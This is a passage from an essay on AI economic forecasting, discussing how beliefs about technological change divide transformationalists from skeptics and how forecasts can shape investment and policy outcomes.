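Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes depend more on beliefs about how technology changes than on technical facts. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They say the camps are separated by three questions that have no scientific answer: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. They describe the last as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster, accelerates if innovations do, and is steady if the two keep pace.

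Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions. A forecaster who takes electricity as the precedent for AI will expect decades of adjustment, while one who takes smartphone apps will expect months, and no measurement made today can prove which precedent is right.

But the claim goes too far. The first question matters little for the economy, since a machine that does a job affects wages whether or not it counts as intelligent. The other two can partly be tested. Hindcasts show how quickly cost forecasts lose accuracy as they look further ahead, and economists can estimate how strongly one task holds back another. Evidence also changes minds. Potlogea and Ho described confident scepticism as the dominant view among economists in June 2025. Thirteen months later, according to Görgen's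 *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. *We Must Act Now* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises the statement as warning of a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. This is only weak evidence that economists changed their minds, since the signatories may not be the people who were sceptical before. Beliefs about history probably matter most for the distant future, where there is least data to correct them.

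### When forecasts change the outcome

Investors and governments act on forecasts, and their actions can make a forecast come true or prevent it. Chip makers used Moore's law as a target, and something similar may be happening with AI. Fisher and Severini suggest that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies with the boldest forecasts are often the ones spending the most, so their spending does not independently confirm their predictions.

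GATE gives a sense of how large the effect could be. When Potlogea and Ho assumed that investors saw a 50 per cent chance that AI would never do more than 30 per cent of tasks, and that developers captured less of the benefit of their research, initial investment fell from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output. Nearly all of the fall came from the investors' doubts.

Belief can't make every forecast come true, however. Governments believed in nuclear power and spent heavily on it, but its costs still rose. Confidence directly increases spending and the number of chips, but it doesn't determine how much capability a given amount of compute will produce. Past AI forecasts have been most accurate about trends in compute and investment, perhaps partly because companies were acting on the same forecasts. In that case, those trends could reverse quickly if investors lost confidence.

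A warning can help prevent the outcome it predicts. The signatories of the July 2026 statement want governments to prepare for economic disruption. If governments do so and the disruption turns out to be mild, the warning will look mistaken even if it was correct when they signed it. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions instead, such as how likely an outcome is with and without a particular policy. The answers are more useful to a government that has to choose, but only one of the two forecasts can be checked, because the government will either adopt the policy or not.
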